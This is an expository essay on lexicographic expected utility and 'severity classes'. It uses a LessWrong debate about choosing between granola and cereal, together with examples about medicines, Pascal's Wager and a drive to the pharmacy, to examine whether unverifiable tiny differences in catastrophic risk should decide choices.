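# Choosing when only a tiny, unverifiable difference in the risk of the worst outcomes separates the options

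## Severity classes and the choice they pose

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what each option will bring about. In its standard form, the agent gives every possible outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Enough of a lesser harm can then outweigh any greater one, so enough mild headaches add up to something worse than a death. Many people reject this because they think some harms are so grave that no quantity of lesser harms could outweigh them, and mathematicians have worked out ways to represent that view numerically. But almost any two options differ slightly in how likely they make the gravest outcomes, usually by an amount that nobody could measure. An agent who puts avoiding those outcomes ahead of everything else seems bound to choose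 on the basis of that tiny difference.

Louis Brown, who defended such priorities on the discussion forum LessWrong in about 2019, described his daily choice between granola and cereal. The destruction of the universe matters more to him than a pleasant crunch, and for all he knows, one of the two breakfasts raises the chance of it by some amount he cannot measure. A commenter suggested one way the choice could have serious effects. The granola manufacturer might belong to a conglomerate with oil interests, in which case buying granola contributes a little to climate change. Should Brown therefore eat the cereal?

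### From dust specks to severity classes

Brown came to the breakfast example through an older puzzle. A dozen years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had asked his readers which is worse: fifty years of torture for one person, or a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three and so on, about 7.6 trillion threes high. People still argue about the question. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) sided with the utilitarians, who count the specks as worse.

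The utilitarian answer, that some finite number of dust specks is worse than the torture, follows from two assumptions. The first is linearity, which means that specks in five people's eyes are five times as bad as a speck in one person's. The second is that values are Archimedean, which means that for any two positive amounts x and y, some finite number of copies of x exceeds y. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can reject either assumption. One participant in the discussion of *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* rejected linearity, arguing that suffering exists only inside a particular mind and that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes never combine into one large pain. Brown kept linearity and rejected the Archimedean assumption.

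He believed that this second way out rarely got proper attention. That may have been true of internet forums, but the mathematics is much older. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* credits Hausner and Thrall with starting the field half a century before that paper appeared, and Rizza lists lexicographically ordered vectors as one of two well-established replacements for the ordinary real-valued utility function. Brown's version is convenient to learn from because he builds it from a single notion.

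Two values are comparable if enough copies of either one would outweigh the other. Most people would consider broken toes and broken arms comparable, since a million broken toes are clearly worse than one broken arm. Brown thinks that dust specks and fifty years of torture are not comparable. Comparability sorts all values into groups called severity classes. Outcomes in the same class can be traded off against one another, but no number of outcomes from a lower class can outweigh one from a higher class. Brown classifies values by magnitude and ignores sign, so great joys can share a class with great miseries. His mathematics doesn't settle whether any joy belongs in the same class as torture, which is a moral question.

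Every outcome then gets a list of numbers, one for each severity class, with the most severe class first. The better of two outcomes is the one with the higher number at the first position where their lists differ, whatever numbers follow. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way. Brown's example has two classes, torture and dust specks. A world with one person being tortured and 100 people with specks in their eyes has the value (−1, −100). A world with no torture and 3^^^3 specks has the value (0, −3^^^3). The second world is better because 0 is greater than −1.

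To compare two options, one has to classify the severity of the difference between them. One torture and one torture plus a speck both belong to the torture class, but they differ only by the speck, so the speck decides between them. Similarly, in the breakfast choice, both bowls come with the existing risk of universal destruction. That shared risk cancels out, however large it is, so only what one bowl adds can matter.

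Brown also checked that the ordering does not depend on arbitrary choices of unit. Suppose Alice measures the top class in tortures, while Bob measures it in units of one torture plus one speck. The world that Alice writes as (−1, −100) is (−1, −99) for Bob, because his unit already includes one of the specks. Bob gets his second coordinate by subtracting Alice's first from her second. They still agree on every comparison. Such a change of units can rescale the top coordinate by a positive factor and move amounts into lower coordinates, but it can never move amounts into higher ones. Two worlds therefore still first differ at the same coordinate, and the difference there keeps its sign.

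Giving torture an enormous number on a single scale cannot replace a full lexicographic ordering once probabilities enter the first coordinate, because that coordinate can then take any value in a continuous range. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) lists lexicographic comparison among the cases in which representing preferences with one real-valued function either loses information or forces an arbitrary aggregation. Suppose a function u did represent the full ordering. For every value x of the first coordinate, u(x, 1) would have to be greater than u(x, 0), which leaves a gap between them. The gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, and each must contain a fraction. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many values of x, so no such function exists.

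Commenters challenged Brown on where one class ends and the next begins. One listed harms in descending order, from fifty years of torture to forty years, and on down to a single day, a broken arm, a broken toe, a papercut and a speck. If the speck is incomparable with the torture, then some harm on the list must be incomparably worse than the next one, even if the steps are as small as a nanosecond. Brown answered that people can recognise a heap of sand without being able to say how many grains make one. That is a fair point, but using "heap" loosely does not commit anyone to the view that one grain can outweigh any number of others.

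His other answer bears more directly on choice under uncertainty. People differ in how much they can endure, so even a short torture has some chance of breaking its victim permanently, which is a harm in the top class. In expectation, a short torture is therefore comparable with a long one. This smooths the upper end of the severity scale. But it also means that the description of a lesser harm must include its small probability of causing a grave one, and it is hard to see why this should apply only to torture. A speck of dust in a driver's eye also has some chance of killing someone.

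### Expected utility, one class at a time

To handle probabilities an agent with severity classes does what any expected-utility maximiser does, separately in each class. It multiplies each outcome's value in the top class by the outcome's probability and adds up, does the same for the next class, and so on down. The result for each option is a list of expected utilities, and the agent compares the lists in order of severity. That is lexicographic expected utility. (The term has another use. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, applies it to a rule in which the probabilities themselves are non-Archimedean. Here the probabilities are ordinary numbers and only the values have classes.)

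Take two classes, catastrophe and everyday enjoyment, and let one catastrophe count as −1 in the top class. Option A carries a one per cent chance of catastrophe and nothing else of interest. Option B is the same except that its chance of catastrophe is higher by one in a trillion:

A = (−0.01, 0)

B = (−0.01 − 10⁻¹², 0)

The first coordinates differ, and an agent that maximises lexicographic expected utility chooses A. The second coordinate never comes into it.

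Most of ordinary expected-utility theory survives this change. The agent's preferences are still transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. They also still obey independence, the principle that mixing the same third prospect into two options, with the same probability, should not reverse the preference between them. But the agent's preferences are no longer continuous across classes. An ordinary maximiser who dislikes torture more than a dust speck will accept some sufficiently small probability of torture to avoid a certain speck. An agent with severity classes compares (−p, 0), the risk of torture, with (0, −1), the certain speck, and takes the speck for every p above zero. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* starts from axioms about preferences and derives this kind of representation. It assumes continuity only within a limited set of prospects and adds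 an axiom of incommensurable preference for whatever lies outside that set. For complete preferences, it deduces the representation directly from the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the usual foundation for expected utility.

### When nothing else differs, and when something does

A and B as just written form a sole-difference case, because they differ only in a tiny probability of a top-class outcome. Such a case is poor evidence that severity classes are fanatical, though critics sometimes cite it, because nearly everyone who doesn't use severity classes chooses A too.

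The reason is that option A stochastically dominates option B, which means that for every possible outcome, A gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. This test requires only a ranking of outcomes, not a view about how much better one is than another. A gives a 0.99 chance of escaping catastrophe, while B gives 0.99 − 10⁻¹². Both are certain to give something at least as good as catastrophe, the worst outcome. For someone who maximises expected utility on a single scale, A's expected utility exceeds B's by 10⁻¹² times the gap in utility between normal life and catastrophe. That difference may be tiny, but it is positive for anyone who thinks catastrophe is worse.

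Now suppose B also brings one unit of enjoyment, whatever happens afterwards. B becomes (−0.01 − 10⁻¹², 1), and the choice becomes a trade-off case, with a tiny difference in the top class against a certain difference in a lower one. Neither option now dominates the other, as we can see by comparing their chances of doing at least as well as each outcome.

| Outcome | A | B, sole-difference case | B, trade-off case |
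|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, with the enjoyment | 0 | 0 | 0.99 − 10⁻¹² |
| No catastrophe, without it | 0.99 | 0.99 − 10⁻¹² | 0.99 − 10⁻¹² |
| Catastrophe, with the enjoyment | 0.99 | 0.99 − 10⁻¹² | 1 |
| Catastrophe, without it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the sole-difference case, A's figures are never lower than B's. In the trade-off case, B is ahead in the first and third rows and A is ahead in the second, so choosing between them requires judging how much the enjoyment is worth against the risk.

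Agents with severity classes still choose A, because the first coordinates still differ. An Archimedean agent's choice depends on how many units of enjoyment it considers as bad to lose as a catastrophe. If that number is above a trillion, A is better, and if it is below, B is better. The destruction of the universe is probably worse than losing a trillion units. Eight billion people eating one breakfast a day get through a trillion breakfasts in about four months, and the end of the universe would prevent far more than that. So an ordinary utilitarian may also give up the nicer breakfast to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of universal destruction. But every Archimedean agent switches to B if the probability is small enough or the enjoyment great enough, while an agent with severity classes keeps choosing A.

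A comment on *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* poses an extreme choice between ten years of annoying pain and a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of excruciating pain for a tenth of a second. Someone who puts excruciating pain in a higher severity class has to choose the ten years. An Archimedean agent would choose the same only if a second of excruciating pain were more than 10¹⁰⁹ times as bad as a second of annoying pain.

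More familiar trade-offs have the same structure. A commenter on Brown's post observed that a person who cared infinitely more about not dying in a crash than about reaching a destination would never drive. Here the difference in risk is tiny but verifiable, because insurers have decent statistics on fatal crashes. Brown mostly accepted the conclusion. He pointed out that a drive may also bring benefits as weighty as the injuries it risks, such as meeting the love of one's life, and said he found it far easier to believe that people should often stay at home than that enough specks outweigh a torture.

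Breakfast is harder to classify. If the two bowls are equally pleasant and Brown knows which one carries the extra risk, he faces a sole-difference case and should avoid that bowl on almost any theory. But he does not know which bowl is riskier, so he cannot use dominance to choose between them. He could try to find out, but tracing the ownership of granola companies takes time, and he would be accepting a certain loss of something lesser for a tiny gain in the top severity class. The choice to investigate is therefore a trade-off case, even if the two bowls taste exactly alike.

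### Two answers to the breakfast question

One commenter in the thread wrote that if Brown takes his priorities seriously, he should list the arguments for granola and for cereal and choose the side with the advantage in the largest severity class, "however microscopic that advantage is". The list would include the argument about the oil conglomerate and any argument against cereal. Several participants concluded that the lower classes would then never decide anything in practice.

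Brown answered that an agent should evaluate choices only on "the highest severity level at which they actually occur". For a choice of breakfast, that level is crunchiness. He called this a strength of the approach and thought people already decide in much the same way, by attending to the most serious matter that an option visibly affects and ignoring the rest.

Brown used the word "actually" to cover more than one idea. At one point he said that the difference between granola and cereal in their effect on universal destruction is too hard to detect, which allows that there is a difference. At another he argued that many everyday actions are isolated enough that we have no reason to expect worse top-class consequences from one than from another. If that amounts to an exact tie in the top class, we may choose by crunchiness without changing the theory. But having no reason to think one option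 worse is weaker than having reason to think the two equal, and a tie requires equality. He also said that researching breakfast would never be worth the time while other choices bear more heavily on the same catastrophe, but this leaves open what to choose once the research stops.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. A commenter told Brown that if he already knew any fact connecting breakfast to grave consequences, however weakly, he should choose on the basis of such facts alone. Who owns the granola company would be such a fact. Brown granted that if he had reason to believe that cereal even slightly raised the chance of universal destruction, that should decide his choice. But he doubted that he had any such reason. Because the numbers are so small, he suspected that any difference he could come up with would reflect his own ignorance rather than a real difference in the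 chances.

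## Why the smallest difference in the top class decides

The critics in Brown's thread reached their conclusion from his theory alone. If the options differ in the top class at all, that difference settles the choice. This follows from the mathematics of severity classes, and in some cases philosophers have wanted this result. In other cases, though, it gives answers that few people can accept.

### What remains without continuity

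Ordinary expected-utility theory requires continuity, which severity classes give up. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern included it among the axioms from which they derived a single numerical utility. Suppose someone prefers an ordinary evening to one with a headache, and the headache to dying. Continuity requires that this person prefer some nonzero chance of dying, with an ordinary evening otherwise, to a certain headache. A matching axiom covers good outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained that the influence of even the most desirable thing becomes as weak as one likes if its chance is small enough, and they thought this plausible.

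Others have been less sure about continuity. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, report the suspicion that theorists assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. As Smith observes in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, many people think one should never risk something terrible for a minor benefit, whatever the probabilities, and anyone who means that literally rejects continuity.

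Two main axioms are then left. One is order, which means that the agent can rank any two gambles and that its rankings are transitive. The other is independence, the principle about mixing a third prospect into both options. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern did mention a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they had in mind agents who cannot rank every pair of options. An agent with severity classes can rank them all.) In 1954 Melvin Hausner worked out a theory of multidimensional utilities for agents whose preferences need not be continuous. Blume and colleagues state the result for gambles p and q over a finite number n of outcomes. If preferences satisfy order, independence and continuity, there is a single utility function u such that

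p is at least as good as q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q),

where u(p) is the expected utility of p. If preferences satisfy only order and independence, there are utility functions u₁ to u_K, with K smaller than n, such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if (u₁(p), …, u_K(p)) ≥ (u₁(q), …, u_K(q)),

where the second "≥" compares the lists lexicographically. Each entry is an expected utility of the familiar kind, so this is lexicographic expected utility. The theorem leaves open the same choice of units on which Alice and Bob differed.

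If the only possible outcomes are catastrophe, a safe day with some small enjoyment and a safe day without it, every gamble is a point in a triangle with those outcomes at its corners. The proof that Blume and colleagues sketch, following Peter Fishburn, then amounts to drawing a straight line through a gamble so that everything the agent prefers to it lies on one side of the line or on the line itself. If the agent's preferences are continuous, it is indifferent between all the gambles on the line, and one utility function is enough. Otherwise it may prefer some gambles on the line to others, and a second function has to rank those. If catastrophe is in the top class, the line contains exactly the gambles with the same probability of catastrophe. The second function doesn't affect any comparison between a gamble on the line and one off it, however close to the line the other gamble is.

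The theorem also holds in both directions, so any rule that ignores the top class once the difference there is small enough must violate order or independence somewhere, or else give up severity classes.

Fishburn (1971), in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, derived the lists directly. He showed that all but one of Hausner's axioms sort the intervals between a worse prospect and a better one into equivalence classes, and that these classes account for the lists' levels. Brown similarly classified the difference between two options by its severity.

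Economists have used such lists to describe cautious investors. In an example that Blume and colleagues take from Chipman, the first utility function is 0 for ruin and 1 for every positive level of wealth, and the second measures the amount of wealth. The investor minimises the probability of ruin and considers expected wealth only when choosing among gambles with the same probability of ruin. The investor would therefore choose a portfolio with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin over one that offers a million times the expected wealth but has a chance of ruin that is higher by one in a trillion. This preference is rather extreme for an investor, but it is consistent with the axioms.

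### Three medicines and a wager

Someone who wants death to outweigh any number of headaches could try giving death an infinite disutility on the ordinary scale instead of using lists. A finite disutility fails for the same reason as with the dust specks, unless each further headache counts for less. Smith considers headache totals that run −1, −1½, −1¾ and never reach −2, the value of a death. But then the tenth person's headache matters much less than the first person's, and it is hard to see why it should.

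Infinite disutility fails in a different way. Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but each may cause a fatal reaction.

| Option | Probability of death | Value with infinite disutility | Utility list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medicine | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second medicine | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Third medicine | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |
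| No medicine | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |

Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all four options tie and the doctor may choose any of them, including the medicine that kills one patient in five. Smith calls this the problem of permissiveness. On the infinite scale, two deaths are also no worse than one. Utility lists handle both cases correctly. Two deaths score (−2, 0), which is worse than (−1, 0) for one death, and the third medicine ranks above the others.

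The third medicine is better by a wide margin here, but the doctor should be just as firm when the margin is much smaller. If a fourth medicine had a fatal risk of 0.000000009 and was otherwise the same as the third, it would be odd to tell the patient that the improvement was too small to bother with. In a sole-difference case like this, we want the top class to decide, however small the difference.

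Philosophers of religion reached the same view through Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should bet on God's existence because even a slight probability of infinitely valuable salvation gives the bet infinite expected utility. Blavatskyy (2022), in *Lexicographic preferences in Pascal's Wager*, restates the argument with two finite payoffs, one before death and one after, and concludes that Pascal assumed lexicographic preferences.

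In its usual form, though, the Wager has the doctor's problem. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) considers someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering only if one's lottery ticket wins. Even someone who ignores the matter and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up wagering for God, so every action comes out equally good.

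To break the tie, George Schlesinger proposed that when the expected utilities are infinite, one should choose the act most likely to win the prize. This rule ranks the outright wager above the coin toss and the coin toss above the lottery ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* treats the rule as an addition that supports Pascal's argument. It also describes using the rule to choose among rival gods who all offer infinite rewards, where it favours the most probable god.

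Hájek preferred to build the same result into the utilities. He required that in any repaired version of the Wager, salvation override every other good and a smaller probability of wagering for God always bring a smaller expected utility, so that the agent has to make that probability as high as it can. Utility lists meet both requirements. But the beer drinker now has a new problem, because under Schlesinger's rule, if beer and lemonade differ at all in how likely they are to lead to salvation, the drinker must order the one more likely to do so.

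### The drive to the pharmacy

The medicines show that lists are better than infinite disutility. They do not show that lists are better than ordinary utilities, because any finite disutility for death would rank the medicines correctly too. To tell those two theories apart we need a trade-off case, and Smith has one. A friend feels a headache coming on, and you could take a short drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. The probability that the drive kills someone is 0.00000001, or one in a hundred million:

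Drive = (−0.00000001, 0)

Stay at home = (0, −1)

The first entries differ, so the ranking requires you to stay at home and let your friend have the headache. Even if a billion friends had headaches, staying at home would score (0, −1,000,000,000) and still rank higher. An Archimedean agent would drive for even one friend, as long as a death is less bad than a hundred million headaches.

The drive carries the same risk of death as the third medicine. Both verdicts come from comparing first entries, so we cannot adjust the numbers to keep the attractive verdict about the medicines and avoid the unattractive one about the drive. The drive also involves the same three outcomes that illustrated continuity: an ordinary evening, a headache and a death. Anyone who thinks the drive is fine accepts continuity for those outcomes, even if they have said that one should never risk something terrible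 for a minor benefit.

This is central to what Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, calls the decision-theoretic critique of lexical priority. Giving one moral consideration lexical priority means ranking it above any amount of another. Critics, including Michael Huemer, who surveys three policies on risk, argue that such priorities lead to unacceptable decisions whenever outcomes are uncertain. Lee-Stronach thinks defenders of lexical priority can answer this critique by drawing more on decision theory.

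The example is a little unfair because it treats staying at home as perfectly safe, and people die at home too. If death has infinite disutility and both options carry some risk of it, both have an expected utility of minus infinity, and you may choose either. Lists break that tie by comparing the risk of dying on the road with the risk of dying at home, so your friend's headache still counts for nothing.

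### The collapse argument

Several commenters on Brown's post thought that every choice is like this. Their argument has three premises:

1. Every act shifts the probability of some top-class outcome.
2. The shifts that two acts produce almost never cancel exactly.
3. The agent acts on the difference that remains.

The lower classes therefore never affect the agent's choices, so an agent with severity classes behaves just like one that values only the top class. One commenter suggested that such an agent might as well treat the top class as its utility function and ignore the rest.

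Brown replied that he could accept a collapse in practice. He had introduced severity classes to answer a theoretical question about whether some harms differ from others in kind, and the answer does not depend on how often the lower classes affect a decision. He objected only to collapsing the theory. An agent that gave the lower classes zero weight would be indifferent between a world with no torture and no dust specks, (0, 0), and a world with no torture and a billion specks, (0, −1,000,000,000). Nearly everyone prefers the first world, and the lexicographic ordering also ranks it higher.

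He is right that two agents can have different values even if they always do the same things. Smith, too, describes principles such as the priority of lives over headaches as being about choices whose outcomes are certain, and the collapse argument doesn't change how certain outcomes are ranked. But people hardly ever choose between certain outcomes. If the argument is sound, someone with severity classes should never let a friend's headache affect what they do, even though they would fetch the painkillers if everything else were exactly equal. Anyone who wants the lower classes to matter in practice therefore has to find a fault in the premises.

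Hájek's point about the beer is not enough to establish premise 1, which requires the probability of the worst outcomes to change with the choice. Many philosophers accept a principle called regularity, which allows a rational agent to give probability zero only to contradictions. The destruction of the universe after breakfast is not a contradiction, so on this principle every breakfast carries some probability of it. But two bowls could both carry a probability of exactly one in a billion. To get a difference, we have to appeal to something like the granola company's oil interests, or to a general belief that the effects of any act spread outwards indefinitely. Brown accepted that small decisions have grave effects of this sort, so he and his critics do not really disagree about premise 1.

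The argument also requires a top class. With finitely many outcomes there always is one, because the list of utilities is finite. With infinitely many outcomes, as Blume and colleagues note, the list may have to be infinite unless one adds an axiom that limits its length, as Fishburn did. Brown allowed for infinitely many classes, in which case there might be no gravest one. He relied on a theorem of Hahn's which guarantees that for any two different values there is still a gravest class in which they differ, so every comparison has an answer. Different classes could then decide different choices, and the agent would not end up valuing only one class. But even a choice at breakfast could still be decided by a class graver than the destruction of the universe.

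### Could the shifts be infinitesimal?

A commenter on Brown's post accepted that acts shift the probability of catastrophe but suggested that the shifts might be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Some number systems contain such quantities, including John Conway's surreal numbers, which Hájek used to give salvation an infinite utility whose expected value shrinks when a coin toss halves the chance of salvation.

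Suppose you are choosing between granola and cereal for breakfast, and a catastrophe is as bad as losing ω units of crunchiness, where ω is an infinite surreal number. If eating the granola raises the probability of catastrophe by 1/ω, the expected loss is ω × 1/ω, or one unit of crunchiness. If the granola is two units crunchier than the cereal, it is still the better choice. Crunchiness can therefore decide the choice even though the catastrophe outweighs any finite number of crunchy breakfasts.

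The mathematics is sound. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for surreal utilities, and they also discuss surreal probabilities. *When No Price Is Right* (2022) cites Halpern's results that utilities using a closely related kind of number can represent every lexicographic preference, so an agent can use them without giving up any of its priorities. Infinitesimals can also appear in an agent's beliefs alone. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* describes agents with a hierarchy of beliefs, who can regard one event as infinitely more likely than another. Similarly, sceptics about Pascal's Wager have given God's existence an infinitesimal probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* records.

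The reply gives no reason to think that breakfast shifts the probability of catastrophe by an infinitesimal amount. Even 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is not infinitesimal. The route from granola to catastrophe passes through ordinary events, such as a purchase, a slightly larger profit and another barrel of oil. If each step has a positive, non-infinitesimal probability given the one before, so does the whole chain. Three steps with a probability of one in a million each give 10⁻¹⁸, which is infinitely greater than any infinitesimal. Any such difference outweighs the infinitesimal ones, so the collapse argument applies again.

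Nor does the reply do anything for the drive to the pharmacy, because one in a hundred million is not infinitesimal either.

### How often do options tie?

In premise 2, "almost never" means "with probability zero". Each possible pair of effects can be drawn as a point in a square, where the horizontal position shows how much granola changes the probability of catastrophe and the vertical position shows how much cereal does. Exact ties all lie on the diagonal, which has length but no area, so it has measure zero. If the probability of where the true point lies is spread smoothly over the square, the probability that it lies on the diagonal is zero. A tie is still possible, just as a dart could land exactly on a chosen line, but we should never expect one. Likewise, the gambles with the same probability of catastrophe formed a line inside the triangle, and that line has no area.

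This is convincing if the probability is spread smoothly, but sometimes it is not. A fair coin gives heads and tails the same probability because of how it is made. An agent that stores probabilities to twelve decimal places will also find many ties, because it has only finitely many values to use. So premise 2 is strongest as a claim about the real effects of two different acts, which have no reason to match exactly, and much weaker as a claim about what somebody believes those effects to be.

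That matters because premise 3 is about an agent acting on a difference, and an agent can act only on a difference in its credences, its degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Suppose two medicines have identical trial records, but one is in fact deadlier by one in a trillion. The doctor cannot choose the safer one on that ground. The collapse argument moves from differences in the world to differences in the agent's beliefs without giving any reason to think that the agent's beliefs will reflect the differences in the world.

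In Smith's version of the theory, the probabilities are the ones that the agent's evidence supports, so a real difference that does not show up in the evidence does not enter the calculation. Smith does not assume that the agent can always follow the rule. He requires only that a theorist could use it to work out which options are permissible. So even when the evidence favours one option by one in a trillion, the agent might have no way of finding that out.

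We could repair the argument by reading all three premises as claims about credences. Premise 3 would then be what lexicographic expected utility requires, and the argument would depend on the other two. If Brown has no evidence at all that distinguishes the bowls, he might by symmetry have the same credence in universal destruction for granola as for cereal. But the critics need only a slight difference. Suppose he is 51 per cent confident that granola is more dangerous and 49 per cent confident that cereal is, with a difference of one in a trillion either way. He then expects granola to be more dangerous by two per cent of one in a trillion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Lexicographic expected utility therefore requires him to eat the cereal, and a rumour about an oil company could be enough to give him that leaning.

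## What it means for a probability difference to be unverifiable

If a rumour about an oil company is enough to decide what Brown eats, a natural objection is that nobody could ever verify the difference it makes. But "unverifiable" can mean several things. We may not know how large the difference is or which option it favours, it may be too small for any experiment to detect, or we may have no evidence about it at all. An agent with severity classes has to treat these cases differently.

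### Size, sign, test and evidence

We often know the direction of a difference without knowing its size. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that eating more salt raises one's expected blood pressure and that leaving after the rush hour shortens one's expected drive. Few people could put a figure on either effect. An Archimedean agent in a trade-off case needs the figure, because it has to weigh the risk against the enjoyment. The direction is enough for an agent with severity classes, because any difference in the first entries decides the choice, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

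Not knowing the sign of a difference is more serious than not knowing its size. Suppose a pharmacist has two bottles of the same medicine and knows that a contaminant has raised the risk of death from one of them by exactly one in a trillion, but she cannot tell which one. Knowing the size of the difference does not help her choose between them.

A difference can also be impossible to test even though we know its sign. Hájek describes a Galton board, an upright board studded with rows of pegs. Balls dropped from the top bounce left and right unpredictably and collect at the bottom in a bell-shaped heap, centred under the point of release. If you move that point to the left, the heap moves left too. If you move it left by only the width of an atom, nobody could detect the change in the heap, but we have the same reason to believe the heap moves left.

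Conversely, a difference may be easy to test even when someone has no evidence of it yet. Two untried medicines look equally safe until people take them, even if one kills one patient in ten.

### How many breakfasts a test would take

We can put a number on what it takes to test a small difference. Suppose a bowl of cereal carries a one-in-a-million chance of some grave outcome, and a bowl of granola carries a chance that is higher by one in a billion. If p is the base rate and d the difference, the usual approximation for comparing two rare events gives the number of trials needed for each option:

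n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / d²

n ≈ 2 × 7.84 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level, which means that if the bowls were equally dangerous, luck alone would produce a false alarm, a result more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, only 5 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power), the expected result has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that cut-off. The 2 is there because both options contribute random variation, and the p because the variance of a count of rare events is about equal to the expected count. The difference is squared because the gap between the two counts grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with the square root of n.

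With 1.6 × 10¹³ bowls of each, we would expect about 16 million grave outcomes from the cereal and about 15,700 more than that from the granola. The gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 5,600, so the expected gap is 2.8 standard deviations, which is 1.96 plus 0.84.

If half of humanity ate granola every morning and the other half ate cereal, this experiment would take almost eleven years. Detecting a difference of one in a trillion at the same base rate would take almost eleven million years. The number of bowls needed depends heavily on the base rate. If cereal carried no risk, 1.6 billion bowls of granola would give an 80 per cent chance of seeing the grave outcome at least once, and a single case would show that granola was riskier. Universal destruction doesn't allow even one informative trial, because nobody would be left to record the result. Any evidence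 about it has to come from knowing how the causes work, as with the Galton board.

A trial can fail to detect a difference that exists, and it can still change an agent's credences. The 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power are conventions about when to announce a result, and much weaker evidence can change a credence. Suppose a thousand people eat granola, a thousand eat another breakfast, and the only person to die that day is a granola eater. One death is too few for a statistician to draw a conclusion, but someone who began with the same opinion of both breakfasts should now think granola very slightly more dangerous. An inconclusive trial can therefore leave an agent with a small difference in its credences, possibly in the wrong direction, and lexicographic expected utility requires the agent to act on it.

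### Chance and ignorance

Brown instead distinguished two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as how a coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* gives the example of a river whose width someone has measured at only five points over several kilometres. The river has a definite width everywhere else too, and more measurements would reduce the uncertainty about it. Brown suspected that any difference he could name between the bowls would be purely epistemic, reflecting his own ignorance.

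He may well be right, but that doesn't seem to justify ignoring the difference. Suppose a doctor knows that one patient in a thousand has a fatal allergy to a drug. Whether her patient has it is already settled, so her uncertainty is entirely epistemic. She should still prefer an otherwise equally good drug without that risk.

The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, count an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and as aleatoric if not, so the classification depends on what the modeller thinks can be reduced. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, note that the two kinds often occur together. The wind on a building varies by chance, but engineers estimate its distribution from limited records, so their model of it is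 also uncertain.

In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel reviewing methods for estimating earthquake hazard compares two models of a site in the eastern United States. One assumes that earthquakes strike at random across a region, and the other assumes definite faults whose number and positions are unknown. The second model contains far more epistemic uncertainty, but both give about the same average hazard. The panel concludes that a decision based on the amount of epistemic uncertainty would therefore depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of model. It adds that a rational person should be as willing to bet on a coin that has landed unseen as on one yet to be tossed, even though all the aleatoric uncertainty has become epistemic once the coin lands.

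### Why doubt about the odds averages out

An agent with precise credences has one exact probability for everything it considers. According to *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis*, the Bayesian school claims that a single probability distribution can represent uncertainty whatever its origin. Such an agent can be unsure of the real chances, but its doubt disappears into an average. Hájek sets out the principle responsible, which David Lewis called the Principal Principle:

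C(E | the chance of E is x) = x

An agent who knows that the chance of catastrophe is x should have credence x in catastrophe. An agent who is unsure of the chance should multiply each possible value by their credence that it is the true one, then add up the results.

Brown's 51 per cent leaning was enough to decide his breakfast, and a far slighter one would do. Suppose the agent has credence 0.500001 that A is safer than B by 10⁻¹², and credence 0.499999 that B is safer than A by the same amount. The expected advantage of A is

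0.500001 × 10⁻¹² − 0.499999 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The agent has almost no idea which option is safer, but its first entries differ by exactly as much as those of someone certain that A is safer by 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so both must choose A. If the agent also doubts that 0.500001 is the right credence, it averages over the alternatives and gets another single number. The top class still determines the choice unless that number makes the expected difference exactly zero.

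If Brown is unsure which bowl is riskier, the size of the possible differences matters again, and he cannot simply choose the bowl that is more likely to be safer. Suppose he is 60 per cent confident that granola is riskier by 10⁻¹⁵ and 40 per cent confident that cereal is riskier by 10⁻¹². On average cereal is riskier by about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so he must eat the granola, even though he thinks it is probably the more dangerous one.

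The National Academies panel likewise recommended basing decisions on the average hazard alone, with one exception. If the estimate may change during a building's lifetime, the possible changes matter too, because an upward revision could force an expensive refit while a downward one would save little. The exception does not help Brown, because choosing a breakfast carries no risk of an expensive refit later.

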